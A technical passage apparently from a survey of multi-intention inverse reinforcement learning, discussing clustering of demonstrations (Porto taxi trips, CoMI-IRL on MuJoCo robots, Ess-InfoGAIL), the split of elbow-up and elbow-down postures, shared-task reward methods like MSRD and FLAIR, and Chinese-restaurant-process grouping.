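The test on real data used GPS records of taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, from 2013 and 2014. The researchers matched the records to a map with 292,604 road segments and 594,933 possible turns. They used 24 features covering road type, number of lanes and part of the city, each multiplied by the segment's length. A trip's feature totals are therefore roughly the distances it covers on each kind of road and in each area.

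Nobody knows how many intentions these trips served. Snoswell and colleagues estimated K by fitting the feature totals with a mixture that can add clusters as needed, and found about three. They then compared the starting points in eight rounds of cross-validation, each with 1,000 trips for training and 8,000 for testing:

| Starting point | EM rounds | Minutes | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
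| K-means, fitted rewards | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 68 ± 34 | 305.55 ± 1.20 |
| K-means, mean features | 4.2 ± 1.1 | 243 ± 64 | 303.99 ± 3.17 |
| Random | 3.3 ± 1.5 | 198 ± 80 | 305.37 ± 3.17 |

Only the fitted start was faster than random starts, saving about 130 minutes. The mean start was, if anything, slower, which the researchers attribute to a substantial violation of the separation assumption. All three versions took just under an hour per round, so the times seem to exclude fitting the starting rewards before the first round, and the actual saving may be smaller.

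EM converged quickly from the fitted start because that start was already close to a point where further updates no longer change the parameters. The theorem means only this by "optimal", so fast convergence isn't evidence that the rewards are right. The likelihoods were too similar to favour any of the three models. All the models had three clusters, so the comparison doesn't show whether separating the trips predicted routes better than one pooled reward would have.

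The inferred rewards were mostly similar whichever start the researchers used. About 85% to 90% of drivers appeared to prefer higher speed limits. The features do not include speed limits, so this presumably reflects the weights on road types. Most drivers also seemed to prefer the northern and western suburbs, perhaps because a large ring road runs through them. The remaining rewards favoured the eastern suburbs, smaller roads or both.

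The result is stable because different starting points led to similar answers, but all the models used the same features and could be wrong in the same way. The regional preferences are especially doubtful, because a taxi driver goes where the passenger asks. A trip to the eastern suburbs adds distance there whether or not the driver likes the area, so its feature totals may reflect the passenger's destination more than the driver's intention. The paper opens with a more convincing example of mixed intentions, in which drivers take different routes between the same two places because some passengers want to save money and others want to save time. The clusters do not clearly correspond to those two aims. A better test would compare only trips with the same start and destination, or ask passengers what they had requested.

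*HAD-Gen* (2025), a method for simulating varied traffic, also clusters trajectories by their features but does not regroup them later. It combines measurements such as speed and distance to nearby vehicles over each vehicle's trajectory, clusters the results into driving styles and infers a maximum entropy reward for each style. It then trains simulated drivers on those rewards. Without EM to reassign trajectories, any clustering mistake affects a style's reward and therefore the simulated traffic.

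Both methods can only find differences that the chosen features record, so Mone and colleagues train a network to learn its own description of each trajectory.

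## Grouping by learned embeddings: five simulated robots

A robot's trajectory records its joint angles, speeds and motor forces at every instant, and a researcher would have to guess which combinations of these indicate the robot's purpose. CoMI-IRL (Contrastive Multi-Intention IRL), by Mone and colleagues, instead trains a network to turn each trajectory into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers. It then clusters the embeddings and infers a separate reward from each cluster.

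### From a trajectory to an embedding

The method first rescales each measurement to follow a bell curve, so that measurements with the largest numbers don't dominate. States and actions then pass through separate small networks, which begin by converting the measurements into sines and cosines of random frequencies. This conversion helps with learning rapidly varying relationships, which neural networks learn less easily than smooth ones. Removing these small networks lowered the ARI of the final clusters from 0.63 to 0.21 for Reacher, an arm with two joints, but made no difference for Pusher, an arm with four.

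Next, the method arranges the states and actions in order and adds an extra item at the front. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes the sequence. Each position can use information from every other, so the extra item can become a summary of the trajectory. That summary, scaled to length 1, is the embedding. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

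### What counts as similar

Nobody tells the network which trajectories share a purpose. Contrastive training relies instead on pairs that certainly belong together because they come from the same trajectory. The method passes each trajectory through the network twice, randomly switching off 10% of the network's internal signals each time, which produces two slightly different embeddings, z and z′. Training pulls these two together and pushes them away from the other trajectories in the batch by minimizing a loss called InfoNCE:

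ℓ_i = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_i′)/η) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k′)/η) ]

The sum covers trajectory i's partner and the embeddings of the other trajectories. Lowering the temperature η makes the loss depend more on the closest neighbours.

Suppose a batch holds three trajectories and η is 0.5. If the first has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner, 0.1 with the second trajectory and −0.3 with the third, the fraction is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If the similarity with the second trajectory rises to 0.9, the loss rises to 0.74. This increase is the same even if the two trajectories have the same purpose, so minimising this loss on its own pushes every trajectory away from every other. Clusters can still form, probably because trajectories that differ a lot are easier to separate than ones that are nearly identical.

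The method therefore also cuts short segments from each trajectory and trains their embeddings to lie close to that of the whole trajectory and to each other. To do this, the network has to pick up whatever stays the same throughout one trajectory but differs in others. That may well be the purpose, as long as the purpose lasts from start to finish. A further term trains a second network to judge whether a summary and a local detail come from the same trajectory, which favours summaries that preserve details. The total loss is

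L = 0.5 L_whole + 1.0 L_detail + 0.5 L_segment + 1.0 L_pair

where L_segment compares segments with whole trajectories and L_pair compares segments with each other. Mone and colleagues trained the network with different parts of this loss and measured the ARI over ten random seeds. Walker is a robot with two legs:

| Parts of the loss | Reacher | Pusher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories only | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
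| Whole trajectories and details | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Whole trajectories and segments | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| All | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the segments.

### Clusters without a preset K

To find the clusters, the method builds a graph that links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar embeddings. It tries 15, 30, 50 and 75 neighbours. If the graph falls into separate pieces, those pieces are the clusters. This was enough for Reacher and Pusher.

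Otherwise, the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups with stronger links inside them than chance would predict. It looks for the division with the highest value of

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − g d_i d_j / 2m]

where the sum covers pairs in the same community. A_ij is the strength of the link between trajectories i and j, d_i is the total strength of i's links, and m is the total strength of all links in the graph. The second term is roughly the strength that links placed at random would have. The resolution g sets how far a community must exceed that level, so a higher g gives more and smaller communities.

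The researcher no longer has to choose K, but the number of clusters now depends on g and the number of neighbours. To choose these, the method tries many combinations and computes the ARI between each result and the results for nearby settings, then keeps the most stable result. This requires no true labels, but stability doesn't show that the clusters match intentions, since grouping car trips by length could be just as stable as grouping them by purpose.

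The method is also worse at finding rare intentions. It discards as noise any community smaller than 2% of the trajectories or five trajectories, whichever is larger. Since every trajectory is linked to at least 15 others, an intention behind 15 or fewer trajectories can never form a separate piece of the graph.

For behaviours that differ only gradually from one another, the method also adjusts each link by up to 30%, depending on how similarly the two robots' movements respond to motor commands. It skips this step when the embeddings already contain the same information.

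### Fitting rewards separately or together

CoMI-IRL can use any single-intention IRL algorithm on its clusters, and Mone and colleagues tried two. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy network, which controls the robot, against a discriminator network, which learns to distinguish the robot's states and actions from the demonstrator's. As *InfoGAIL* (2017) notes, this produces a policy without directly estimating a reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) works similarly but recovers an explicit reward function.

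The main rival in the experiments was Ess-InfoGAIL, which finds groups and learns to imitate them at the same time. It builds on *InfoGAIL*, which gives the policy an extra input, a code c with K possible values. A third network, Q, tries to guess the code from the robot's states and actions, and training maximizes

E[log Q(c | s, a)] + H(c)

where H(c) is the entropy of the code. This is a lower limit on how much the behaviour reveals about the code. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is 0.69. If both codes produce the same behaviour, Q can only guess, and the total is at best zero. If Q is always right, the total is 0.69. The policy therefore learns a distinct behaviour for each code, while the discriminator keeps those behaviours close to the demonstrations.

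These codes need not correspond to intentions and could equally separate fast movements from slow ones. In *Ess-InfoGAIL*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023) therefore labelled 0.5% to 2% of the data to tie the codes to known behaviours. They also let the frequency of each code adjust during training, because some behaviours are much rarer than others. They tested this on Reacher with six targets and up to 100 times as many demonstrations of the most common behaviour as of the rarest. The normalized mutual information between codes and behaviours, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.66 for *Ess-InfoGAIL* and 0.30 for *InfoGAIL*. The limitations they list include the need for a few labels in every category and for a preset K.

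Mone and colleagues object that the grouping depends on the policy in such methods. If the policy never learns to run backwards, Q has no such behaviour to connect with that code, and the grouping suffers. In CoMI-IRL, failed imitation can't affect the clusters. A researcher can also plot the embeddings and inspect the clusters before learning any rewards.

Separating the steps also prevents the rewards from correcting bad clusters. If a cluster mixes trips to two targets, the IRL algorithm will fit one reward to both, and no later step will separate them. In LiMIIRL, the EM rounds could still separate them. Inspecting the clusters helps only if the researcher can recognise a bad one, which is difficult when nobody knows the true groups.

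### The robots and their demonstrations

The five robots come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Reacher moves the tip of its arm to one of six targets, and Pusher pushes a cylinder to one of six places. Walker, Hopper (which has one leg) and HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) each move forwards, move backwards or stay balanced. So K\* is 6 for Reacher and Pusher and 3 for the others.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each behaviour mode, recorded 100 demonstrations per mode and withheld the labels. They removed the target's position from the recorded states of the two arms because it would have revealed the mode. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

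They compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL and with k-means on the original trajectories, setting K to 3, 6 and 12 for both. A fourth method applied the graph clustering to the original trajectories, without embeddings. K-means and the plain graph method used the same IRL algorithms and settings as CoMI-IRL, so they differed from it only in how they formed clusters. The average ARIs for three of the robots were:

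| Method | K | Reacher (K\* = 6) | Pusher (K\* = 6) | Walker (K\* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 3 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| K-means | 6 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| K-means | 12 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 3 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 6 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Graph without embeddings | inferred | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| CoMI-IRL | inferred | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

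On Pusher, the embeddings were unnecessary. K-means sorted the trajectories perfectly when K was 6, and the plain graph method did so without being given K. On Hopper, CoMI-IRL and k-means with K set to 3 both scored perfectly.

The embeddings made a large difference on Reacher and Walker, which were harder. Reacher's arm starts each trip from a random position, so two trips to the same target can involve very different joint angles. Even with the correct K, k-means scored only 0.24 on Reacher and 0.46 on Walker. CoMI-IRL scored 0.63 and 0.77, although it found twelve clusters on Reacher, two for each target.

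The results don't show that separating the two steps is better in general. K-means also forms its clusters before any reward is fitted, but on Reacher it did worse than Ess-InfoGAIL at every K except 12, so CoMI-IRL's advantage there must come mainly from the embeddings. The transformer also has more information than Q, because it reads a whole trajectory while Q predicts the code from one state and action at a time. A single step early in a trajectory may reveal little about which target the arm is heading for.

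The success of contrastive training is somewhat surprising because Fu and colleagues found little benefit from it. They added a contrastive loss and adjustable code frequencies to *InfoGAIL*, using random noise to create extra examples. Mutual information barely changed on Reacher, from 0.30 to 0.31, and fell on Walker, from 0.66 to 0.62. The ablation results of Mone and colleagues suggest a reason, since their own method also did poorly on those two robots until it compared segments with whole trajectories.

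### When K is wrong

If Ess-InfoGAIL has too few codes, it has to represent several behaviours with one code, and trajectories from the extra modes get mixed in with the others. It also has to use every code, so having too many makes it divide behaviours that belong together. On Pusher, raising K from 6 to 12 lowered Ess-InfoGAIL's ARI from 0.75 to 0.32. The ARI for K-means fell less, from 1.00 to 0.74.

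Setting K to 3 on Pusher appears to have barely affected Ess-InfoGAIL, whose ARI was 0.73 instead of 0.75. But 0.73 is too high to be the score for sorting all the demonstrations. The best way to put six equal groups into three clusters is to merge them in pairs, which gives an ARI of only 0.57. The researchers may have scored only some of the behaviours, or scored trajectories generated by the policies instead of the demonstrations. The scores for Ess-InfoGAIL and the clustering methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

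Mone and colleagues also ran each policy for 100 episodes per mode and scored it by the true reward. The table gives CoMI-IRL's advantage over Ess-InfoGAIL as an effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

| Robot and IRL algorithm in CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, AIRL | 4.52 | 2.43 | 2.83 |
| Reacher, GAIL | 4.65 | 2.37 | 2.86 |
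| Pusher, AIRL | 3.60 | 2.05 | 2.61 |
| Pusher, GAIL | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Walker, AIRL | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Walker, GAIL | not significant | not significant | not significant |

On both arms, the advantage was smallest when Ess-InfoGAIL had the correct K. Its policies were also significantly better at K = 6 than at either other value, so a wrong K harmed the behaviour as well as the groups.

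But much of CoMI-IRL's advantage on Pusher came from the IRL algorithm. The effect size against Ess-InfoGAIL at the correct K was 2.05 with AIRL, but only 0.23 with GAIL, which is closer to what Ess-InfoGAIL uses. On Reacher, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference, so the evidence that better groups led to better policies is stronger there.

Other comparisons show that policy scores don't always match cluster quality. On Walker, the plain graph method had an ARI of 0.45, against 0.77 for CoMI-IRL, yet its policies scored significantly higher with GAIL. On Pusher, k-means with K set to 6 formed the same clusters as CoMI-IRL, but its AIRL policies scored significantly lower, with an effect size of 1.55. Because the clusters were identical, grouping can't explain this difference. It may reflect chance variation in training, in which case some of the other differences could too.

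CoMI-IRL reports a running time of about 39 minutes for Pusher, compared with 46 for Ess-InfoGAIL at the correct K. The 39 minutes include reward learning for only one of the six clusters, on the grounds that the clusters can run in parallel. Running them one after another would bring the total to nearly two hours.

### How accurate the rewards were

Rearranging the formula for the EPIC distance gives the correlation between the inferred and true rewards, r = 1 − 2 × distance². The table applies this to the average distances, so the correlations are approximate. For Ess-InfoGAIL, it uses the runs with the correct K:

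| Robot | CoMI-IRL with AIRL: distance (correlation) | CoMI-IRL with GAIL | Ess-InfoGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.34 (0.77) | 0.49 (0.51) | 0.64 (0.18) |
| Hopper | 0.56 (0.36) | 0.72 (−0.03) | 0.70 (0.01) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.44 (0.61) | 0.37 (0.72) | 0.62 (0.24) |
| Walker | 0.61 (0.25) | 0.58 (0.34) | 0.68 (0.08) |
| Reacher | 0.71 (−0.01) | 0.78 (−0.20) | 0.62 (0.23) |

CoMI-IRL's better algorithm learned rewards significantly closer to the true reward than Ess-InfoGAIL's on every robot except Reacher. On Reacher, it learned a separate reward for each of its twelve clusters, and these were less accurate than Ess-InfoGAIL's six rewards.

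Pusher and Hopper are the most informative cases because their clusters were perfect, so all the remaining error must come from reward learning. The learned rewards were fairly accurate on Pusher with AIRL but poor on Hopper with either algorithm, which shows that perfect grouping does not guarantee an accurate reward.

GAIL's design may partly explain its poor result on Hopper. If the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than assign every input a 50% chance of coming from the expert, so its output contains no information about the goal. This can't fully explain the result, because GAIL gave more accurate rewards than AIRL on HalfCheetah and Walker.

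Bad grouping also didn't always make the rewards measurably worse. When both methods used the IRL algorithm that suited CoMI-IRL best, k-means with the wrong K was significantly less accurate than CoMI-IRL in only one case across Pusher, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. In that case, Pusher with K set to 3, the distance rose from 0.34 to 0.43 and the correlation fell to about 0.63. On Walker, k-means with K set to 6 had an ARI of only 0.30, but its average distance with GAIL was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for CoMI-IRL.

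Grouping may still matter, because with five seeds and large variation between runs, the experiments could easily miss moderate differences. The IRL algorithms' errors may also be large enough to hide the effect of a few misassigned trajectories. The choice between AIRL and GAIL changed the average distance on Pusher by 0.16, more than the 0.09 that k-means lost by merging the six targets into three clusters.

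### Adding new behaviours

A method like Ess-InfoGAIL needs a larger K and complete retraining to handle a new behaviour. CoMI-IRL can keep its existing rewards and learn new ones only for new clusters. To test this, Mone and colleagues trained CoMI-IRL on three of the six modes for each arm and two of the three modes for the other robots, then added the rest.

The method first fine-tunes the network on the old and new trajectories together, with a penalty on large changes to the old embeddings. The old embeddings still shift a little, so it clusters the old trajectories again, aiming for the same number of clusters as before. It then measures how far each new trajectory is from the centre of the nearest old cluster. New trajectories that are close enough join that cluster, and the others form new clusters.

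On Pusher, the method went from three clusters to six and kept its perfect ARI. On Reacher, it again found two clusters per target, going from six to twelve. It divided the behaviours of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker too finely. Each has three modes, but the method ended with five clusters on one robot and four on the other two. According to Mone and colleagues, this did not significantly hurt performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Walker, the method split the new behaviour into a large cluster and a small one. The policy from the large cluster did well, but the one from the small cluster was erratic.

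Even with the extra cluster, Walker's final ARI was 0.88, higher than the 0.77 it reached when all the behaviours arrived together. This is probably because the new behaviour arrived in a separate batch and the method clusters old and new data separately, so the order of arrival provided some of the missing labels. A robot that records everything as it happens would not have this information.

The researchers added only new behaviours, so the experiment also avoided a likely problem with recognising old ones. Each cluster has a radius, set at 1.2 times the distance that covers 95% of its members. A new trajectory joins the cluster only if it lies at most 5% or 10% of that radius from the centre, depending on the robot. Many of the cluster's own members probably lie farther out, so a fresh demonstration of an old behaviour could easily count as new. The researchers suggest setting the limit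 from the data instead, for example at a distance that covers 99% of known members, which would be at least eight times as large.

### Clusters of policies or of intentions

None of the demonstrations came from people. Each mode had one expert and the same number of demonstrations, and the goals were clearly different. Mone and colleagues expect real behaviour to differ in subtler ways, and note that the graph becomes harder to divide reliably as groups become more numerous and unequal. They also adjusted some of the network's settings by hand for each robot, and it would be harder to tell which settings worked without true labels. They call for a user study with real-world data and suggest using human feedback to check whether the clusters match people's stated intentions.

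Because each mode had only one expert, the experiments also can't show whether the network got a good ARI by distinguishing the experts' goals or the habits of their particular policies. Two policies trained separately to run forwards can have different gaits. A useful test would be to train several experts for each goal and check whether demonstrations of the same goal end up in the same cluster.

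## A robot arm with one target and two elbow positions: when groups are too fine

The Reacher arm has a shoulder and an elbow, and it can touch most points within reach with the elbow bent either way. CoMI-IRL separated the two postures, so it found twelve clusters for six targets. Mone and colleagues measured the elbow angles and found that every target had one cluster with positive angles, which they call elbow-up, and one with negative angles, which they call elbow-down. For one target, the average angles were 112° and −53°.

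CoMI-IRL's low ARI of 0.63 appears to come entirely from splitting demonstrations of the same target, not from mixing different targets in one cluster. A method that cut each target's 100 demonstrations into equal halves and made no other mistake would score 0.62.

Mone and colleagues present this as structure that their method discovered. Their definition of a behavioural mode includes the strategy as well as the goal, and they point out that having both clusters lets a user choose how the arm bends. The policies trained on the clusters kept to their postures, with elbow angles for the same target that averaged 103° and −49° and varied by only a degree or two. Ess-InfoGAIL usually learned a single posture per target, so it didn't offer that choice.

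The extra clusters are useful if the demonstrator cares about the elbow position. Someone teaching a robot to reach across a crowded table may want the elbow up so that it clears the glasses, and pooling those demonstrations with elbow-down ones would hide that preference. But if the elbow position only reflects where the arm happened to start, splitting the demonstrations makes it look like a preference.

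Posture was incidental in the Reacher data because each target's expert used both postures, and the true reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target. The twelve clusters describe the behaviour accurately, but there were only six intentions.

### What the split did to the rewards

Suppose that touching the target is worth 1 and the elbow doesn't matter. An IRL algorithm that sees only elbow-up demonstrations might infer a penalty of 3 for having the elbow down, and one that sees only elbow-down demonstrations might infer the opposite:

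| Situation | True reward | Elbow-up cluster | Elbow-down cluster | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On target, elbow up | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| On target, elbow down | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Off target, elbow up | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Off target, elbow down | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

If the four situations are equally common, each cluster's reward has a correlation of only 0.32 with the true reward. The error would also change behaviour if an obstacle prevented the arm from touching the target with its elbow up. An agent with the elbow-up reward would then stay off the target, because it gets 0 for staying off and −2 for touching the target with the elbow down.

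Taking the larger reward in each situation recovers the true reward exactly. Whichever way the elbow bends, one of the two rewards comes from demonstrations with that posture and contains no penalty for it. Mone and colleagues applied the same idea to the learned rewards. The table shows the average EPIC distances from the true reward, with approximate correlations in brackets:

| Method | Separate rewards | Maximum over combined rewards |
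|---|---|---|
| CoMI-IRL with AIRL | 0.71 (−0.01) | 0.54 (0.42) |
| CoMI-IRL with GAIL | 0.78 (−0.20) | 0.62 (0.24) |
| K-means with AIRL, K = 12 | 0.67 (0.09) | 0.63 (0.20) |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | 0.71 (0.00) | 0.71 (−0.01) |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | 0.62 (0.23) | – |
| Graph without embeddings, AIRL | 0.69 (0.06) | – |

Measured on their own, CoMI-IRL's rewards were slightly less accurate than those of the plain graph method, which had barely separated the targets. Yet CoMI-IRL's policies with AIRL scored 0.94 on a scale where the expert scores 1, while the plain graph method's scored 0.26. A policy trained on elbow-up demonstrations can reach the target well even if its reward is wrong about every elbow-down position.

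Combining the rewards helped CoMI-IRL much more than the other methods, which suggests that its clusters were complementary halves of the same task. But a correlation of 0.42 is far from perfect, so splitting was not the only source of error. Mone and colleagues found CoMI-IRL's combined reward significantly better than the other methods' combined rewards, but they report no test against Ess-InfoGAIL's six separate rewards, the closest competitor that needs no combining.

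The improvement also depends on knowing which clusters to combine. The paper describes the combined reward as a maximum over the "sub-mode reward networks" but gives no rule for pairing clusters. Its analysis of elbow angles lists the clusters by true target, so the pairing probably used the true labels. If so, 0.54 is what the clusters could achieve when paired using those labels, and 0.71 is the result without them.

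One could pair the clusters without labels by using the joint angles to calculate where the fingertip ends up. However, this assumes that the goal is the fingertip's position and not the elbow's angle, which is what IRL was supposed to infer.

The maximum can also fail because IRL cannot determine a constant added to a reward. The elbow-up reward might come out 5 higher in every situation. It would then be the larger reward everywhere, so the maximum would equal it, including its penalty. Averaging the two rewards would avoid this and recover the true reward in the example. The maximum works better when a network gives low but erratic scores to the posture absent from its training data, because those scores would distort only the average.

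Even when each group is pure, splitting also leaves more of the reward undetermined, because fewer demonstrations cover fewer situations. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this problem by treating each task's policy as a combination of a few patterns common to all tasks. Demonstrations of one task then help to estimate rewards in states that another task's demonstrations never reach, although each task keeps its own reward. In experiments across three domains, this method improved the rewards inferred outside the demonstrated states. With 128 tasks, it was also up to 13 times as fast as a method that fitted each task separately.

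### A shared goal with a personal style

Instead of fitting separate rewards and combining them later, an algorithm can learn what the demonstrators share and how they differ at the same time. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward behind strategy i as

R_i(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + α_i S_i(s, a)

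R₀ is the task reward, which all demonstrators share, S_i is the reward for following strategy i, and α_i sets how much the strategy counts. In tennis, R₀ would reward winning the point and S_i would reward a style of play, such as rushing to the net. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), trains a policy for each strategy along with a discriminator D_i, as in AIRL. It adjusts the rewards to maximize

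Σ_i { E_demo[log D_i] + E_policy[log(1 − D_i)] − α_i E‖S_i‖ }

The first two terms favour rewards that are high for the demonstrations and low for the policy's imitations. They don't determine how to divide the reward between task and strategy, because adding something to R₀ and subtracting it from every α_i S_i leaves each total unchanged. The last term settles this by penalizing large strategy rewards, which pushes whatever the strategies have in common into R₀.

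In the elbow example, if α is 1 and the penalty grows with the square of the strategy reward, R₀ is the average of the two clusters' rewards. This average is −0.5 on the target and −1.5 off it, whichever way the elbow bends. R₀ is therefore 1 higher on the target than off it, as it should be, and the preference for a posture remains in the strategy rewards.

Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 20 strategies, and on Hopper with two, hopping and crawling. Over a varied set of trajectories, the inferred task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for Hopper. Ordinary AIRL's correlations were 0.51 and 0.89, because it mixed some of the strategies into the task reward. These correlations compare whole trajectories, so they can't be compared directly with those derived from EPIC distances.

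The strategy rewards for the pole had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true preferences, compared with 0.64 when AIRL learned from each strategy's demonstrations alone. The difference was barely significant (one-sided p = 0.043). The simulations also suited the method, because the researchers had created the strategies by adding a bonus for diverse behaviour to the task reward, so the data had the same additive form as the model.

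The researchers then asked ten students to guide a robot arm by hand through three table tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. The inferred task reward, R₀, averaged 1.48 for the successful demonstrations and 1.28 for copies altered so that the ball was not returned. This is some evidence that R₀ measured success and not just style, although altered copies are an easier test than real misses.

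MSRD requires a strategy label for each demonstration, and it assumes that all demonstrators are doing the same task and prioritize it over style. It doesn't avoid the pairing problem on Reacher, because it would need information about which two clusters share a target. It also needs demonstrations that vary in style. If every demonstrator kept the elbow up, MSRD would count that posture as part of the task.

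*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) introduces FLAIR, a method that removes the need for strategy labels. FLAIR receives demonstrations one at a time and first tries to imitate each one by taking a weighted average of the actions its existing policies recommend. If the result is close enough to the demonstration, FLAIR stores only the weights. Otherwise it trains a new policy and keeps it as a new strategy if it does better than the weighted average.

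FLAIR updates the rewards with the MSRD objective and an extra term that makes the strategy rewards more distinct. For example, if a demonstration has a weight of one quarter on the slice, the slice reward should make it one quarter as probable as a pure slice. Its total slice reward should therefore be ln 4 (about 1.39) lower than a pure slice's.

Averaging makes sense for strokes, since a mixture of topspin and slice produced something like a push. It would probably fail for the two elbow positions, because their average may not reach the target. FLAIR would then keep them as separate strategies, but could still learn one task reward from both.

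Chen and colleagues tested FLAIR on the pole, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. The correlations between inferred and true task rewards were 0.95, 0.61 and 0.58, about 18% higher on average than those of the best alternatives. In a larger test, they generated 100 demonstrations from five basic policies and random mixtures of them. FLAIR created 17 strategies for the pole, 10 for the lander and 6 for the walker. Chen and colleagues call these sets concise, and all three are much smaller than 100, but 17 is more than three times the number of basic policies. Sharing a task reward makes such oversplitting less harmful but does not prevent it.

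The best evidence from people comes from a second table tennis experiment, in which 28 participants demonstrated their preferred stroke and then rated robots that imitated it. FLAIR's mixtures scored 66.9 for the task and 96.6 for matching the person's style, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for policies learned from scratch. Because the participants rated policies, the scores don't show whether FLAIR correctly divided their rewards into task and style.

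Recent methods share other parts of the learning problem across demonstrators. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) clusters unlabelled demonstrations while learning personal reward weights and a shared set of hard constraints, such as places no demonstrator may enter. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, 2025) penalizes differences between the demonstrators' rewards and trains a network to predict the preferences behind unlabelled trajectories.

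All these models separate what is common from what varies, which is not always the same as separating goals from style. If two of ten demonstrators keep the elbow up to avoid hitting a person beside the robot, MSRD would treat this as a strategy, although it may matter more to them than reaching the target. A penalty on differences would also shrink a real disagreement about goals. Fitting each cluster separately preserves such disagreements but treats habits as if they were goals.

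### Telling a goal from a habit

Changing the starting position can show how much the posture matters to the demonstrator. Suppose the arm starts with its elbow down, and bending it the other way takes 1 unit of extra effort. In the Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1, a demonstrator who doesn't care about posture would still switch 27% of the time. One who switches 90% of the time must value the elbow-up posture at 1 + ln(0.9/0.1) = 3.2 units. The demonstrations may already contain this evidence if their starting positions vary enough.

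Another test is to block one elbow position with an obstacle. A demonstrator who then reaches the target using the other position evidently cares more about reaching the target than about elbow position, but may still mildly prefer one position. Villin and colleagues' algorithm for choosing informative environments could help select such tests, provided each demonstrator's reward stays the same when the environment changes.

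Some uncertainty is easier to resolve by asking the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations, either because the person doesn't care about it or because keeping the cup upright takes all their attention. The paper's model gives each feature a weight θ_i and a reliability β_i. Behaviour depends only on the product β_iθ_i, so a product near zero could mean that the feature is unimportant or that the person neglected it.

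Their method looks for features that vary more than they would if the demonstrator were controlling them. It compares each feature's observed variance with its variance in simulations where a policy either optimizes the feature or ignores it. A language model helps exclude features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, these targeted questions led to more accurate rewards than random questions or collecting more demonstrations.

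Clustering first could make this test fail. For the Reacher target with average elbow angles of 112° and −53°, the standard deviation of the elbow angle over all the demonstrations is about 84° if the two clusters are equally large. The robot would probably ask about the elbow. Within the clusters, the standard deviations are only 17° and 8°, so the expert would appear to be controlling the elbow carefully. The grouping creates this apparent preference, as it did with the commuters sorted by route. The variance should therefore be checked across both clusters before fitting separate rewards.

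*Masked IRL* (2025) uses the person's instructions instead. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the robot's state, then marks which parts are relevant. Training penalizes changes in the reward when only the irrelevant parts change. If the instruction is to touch a target, the language model would probably mark the elbow angle as irrelevant, and the elbow-up and elbow-down demonstrations could then support the same reward. But if the person wanted the elbow up and didn't say so, the learned reward could leave out a preference that the demonstrations had shown.

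## An unknown number of intentions, and trajectories that fit more than one

CoMI-IRL produced twelve clusters for six targets before it inferred any reward. Other methods infer the number of groups together with the rewards. Statisticians call these methods nonparametric because the number of groups can grow with the data.

### Joining a group or starting a new one

Most of these methods rely on the Chinese restaurant process, named after a picture in which each new customer either joins an occupied table or sits down at an empty one. A trajectory joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with a probability proportional to a constant α:

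P(join group k) = M_k / (M − 1 + α)
P(start a new group) = α / (M − 1 + α)

Here M_k is the number of other trajectories in group k, and M is the total number of trajectories, including the new one. Suppose nine car trips form a careful group of six and a hurried group of three, and α is 1. A tenth trip has a 60% chance of joining the careful group, a 30% chance of joining the hurried group and a 10% chance of starting a new one. If α were 3, the chances would be 50%, 25% and 25%.

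To account for how the driver drove, the algorithm multiplies each of these odds by the probability of the trip under that group's reward, using a randomly drawn reward for the possible new group. Suppose the tenth trip is ten times as probable under the hurried reward as under the careful one, and four times as probable under the new reward. The careful group then has a weight of 6 × 1, the hurried group 3 × 10 and the new group 1 × 4, so the chances become 15%, 75% and 10%. On long trajectories, the rewards usually affect the result more than the group sizes do, so the sizes and α matter most when a trajectory is short or ambiguous.

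The algorithm goes through the trajectories repeatedly. It removes each one from its group, reassigns it using these odds and updates the rewards. A group that loses its last member disappears, so the number of groups can fall as well as rise. A new group starts with a random reward, which seldom fits a trajectory well, so it may take many attempts before one forms.

### Driving, computer games and onions

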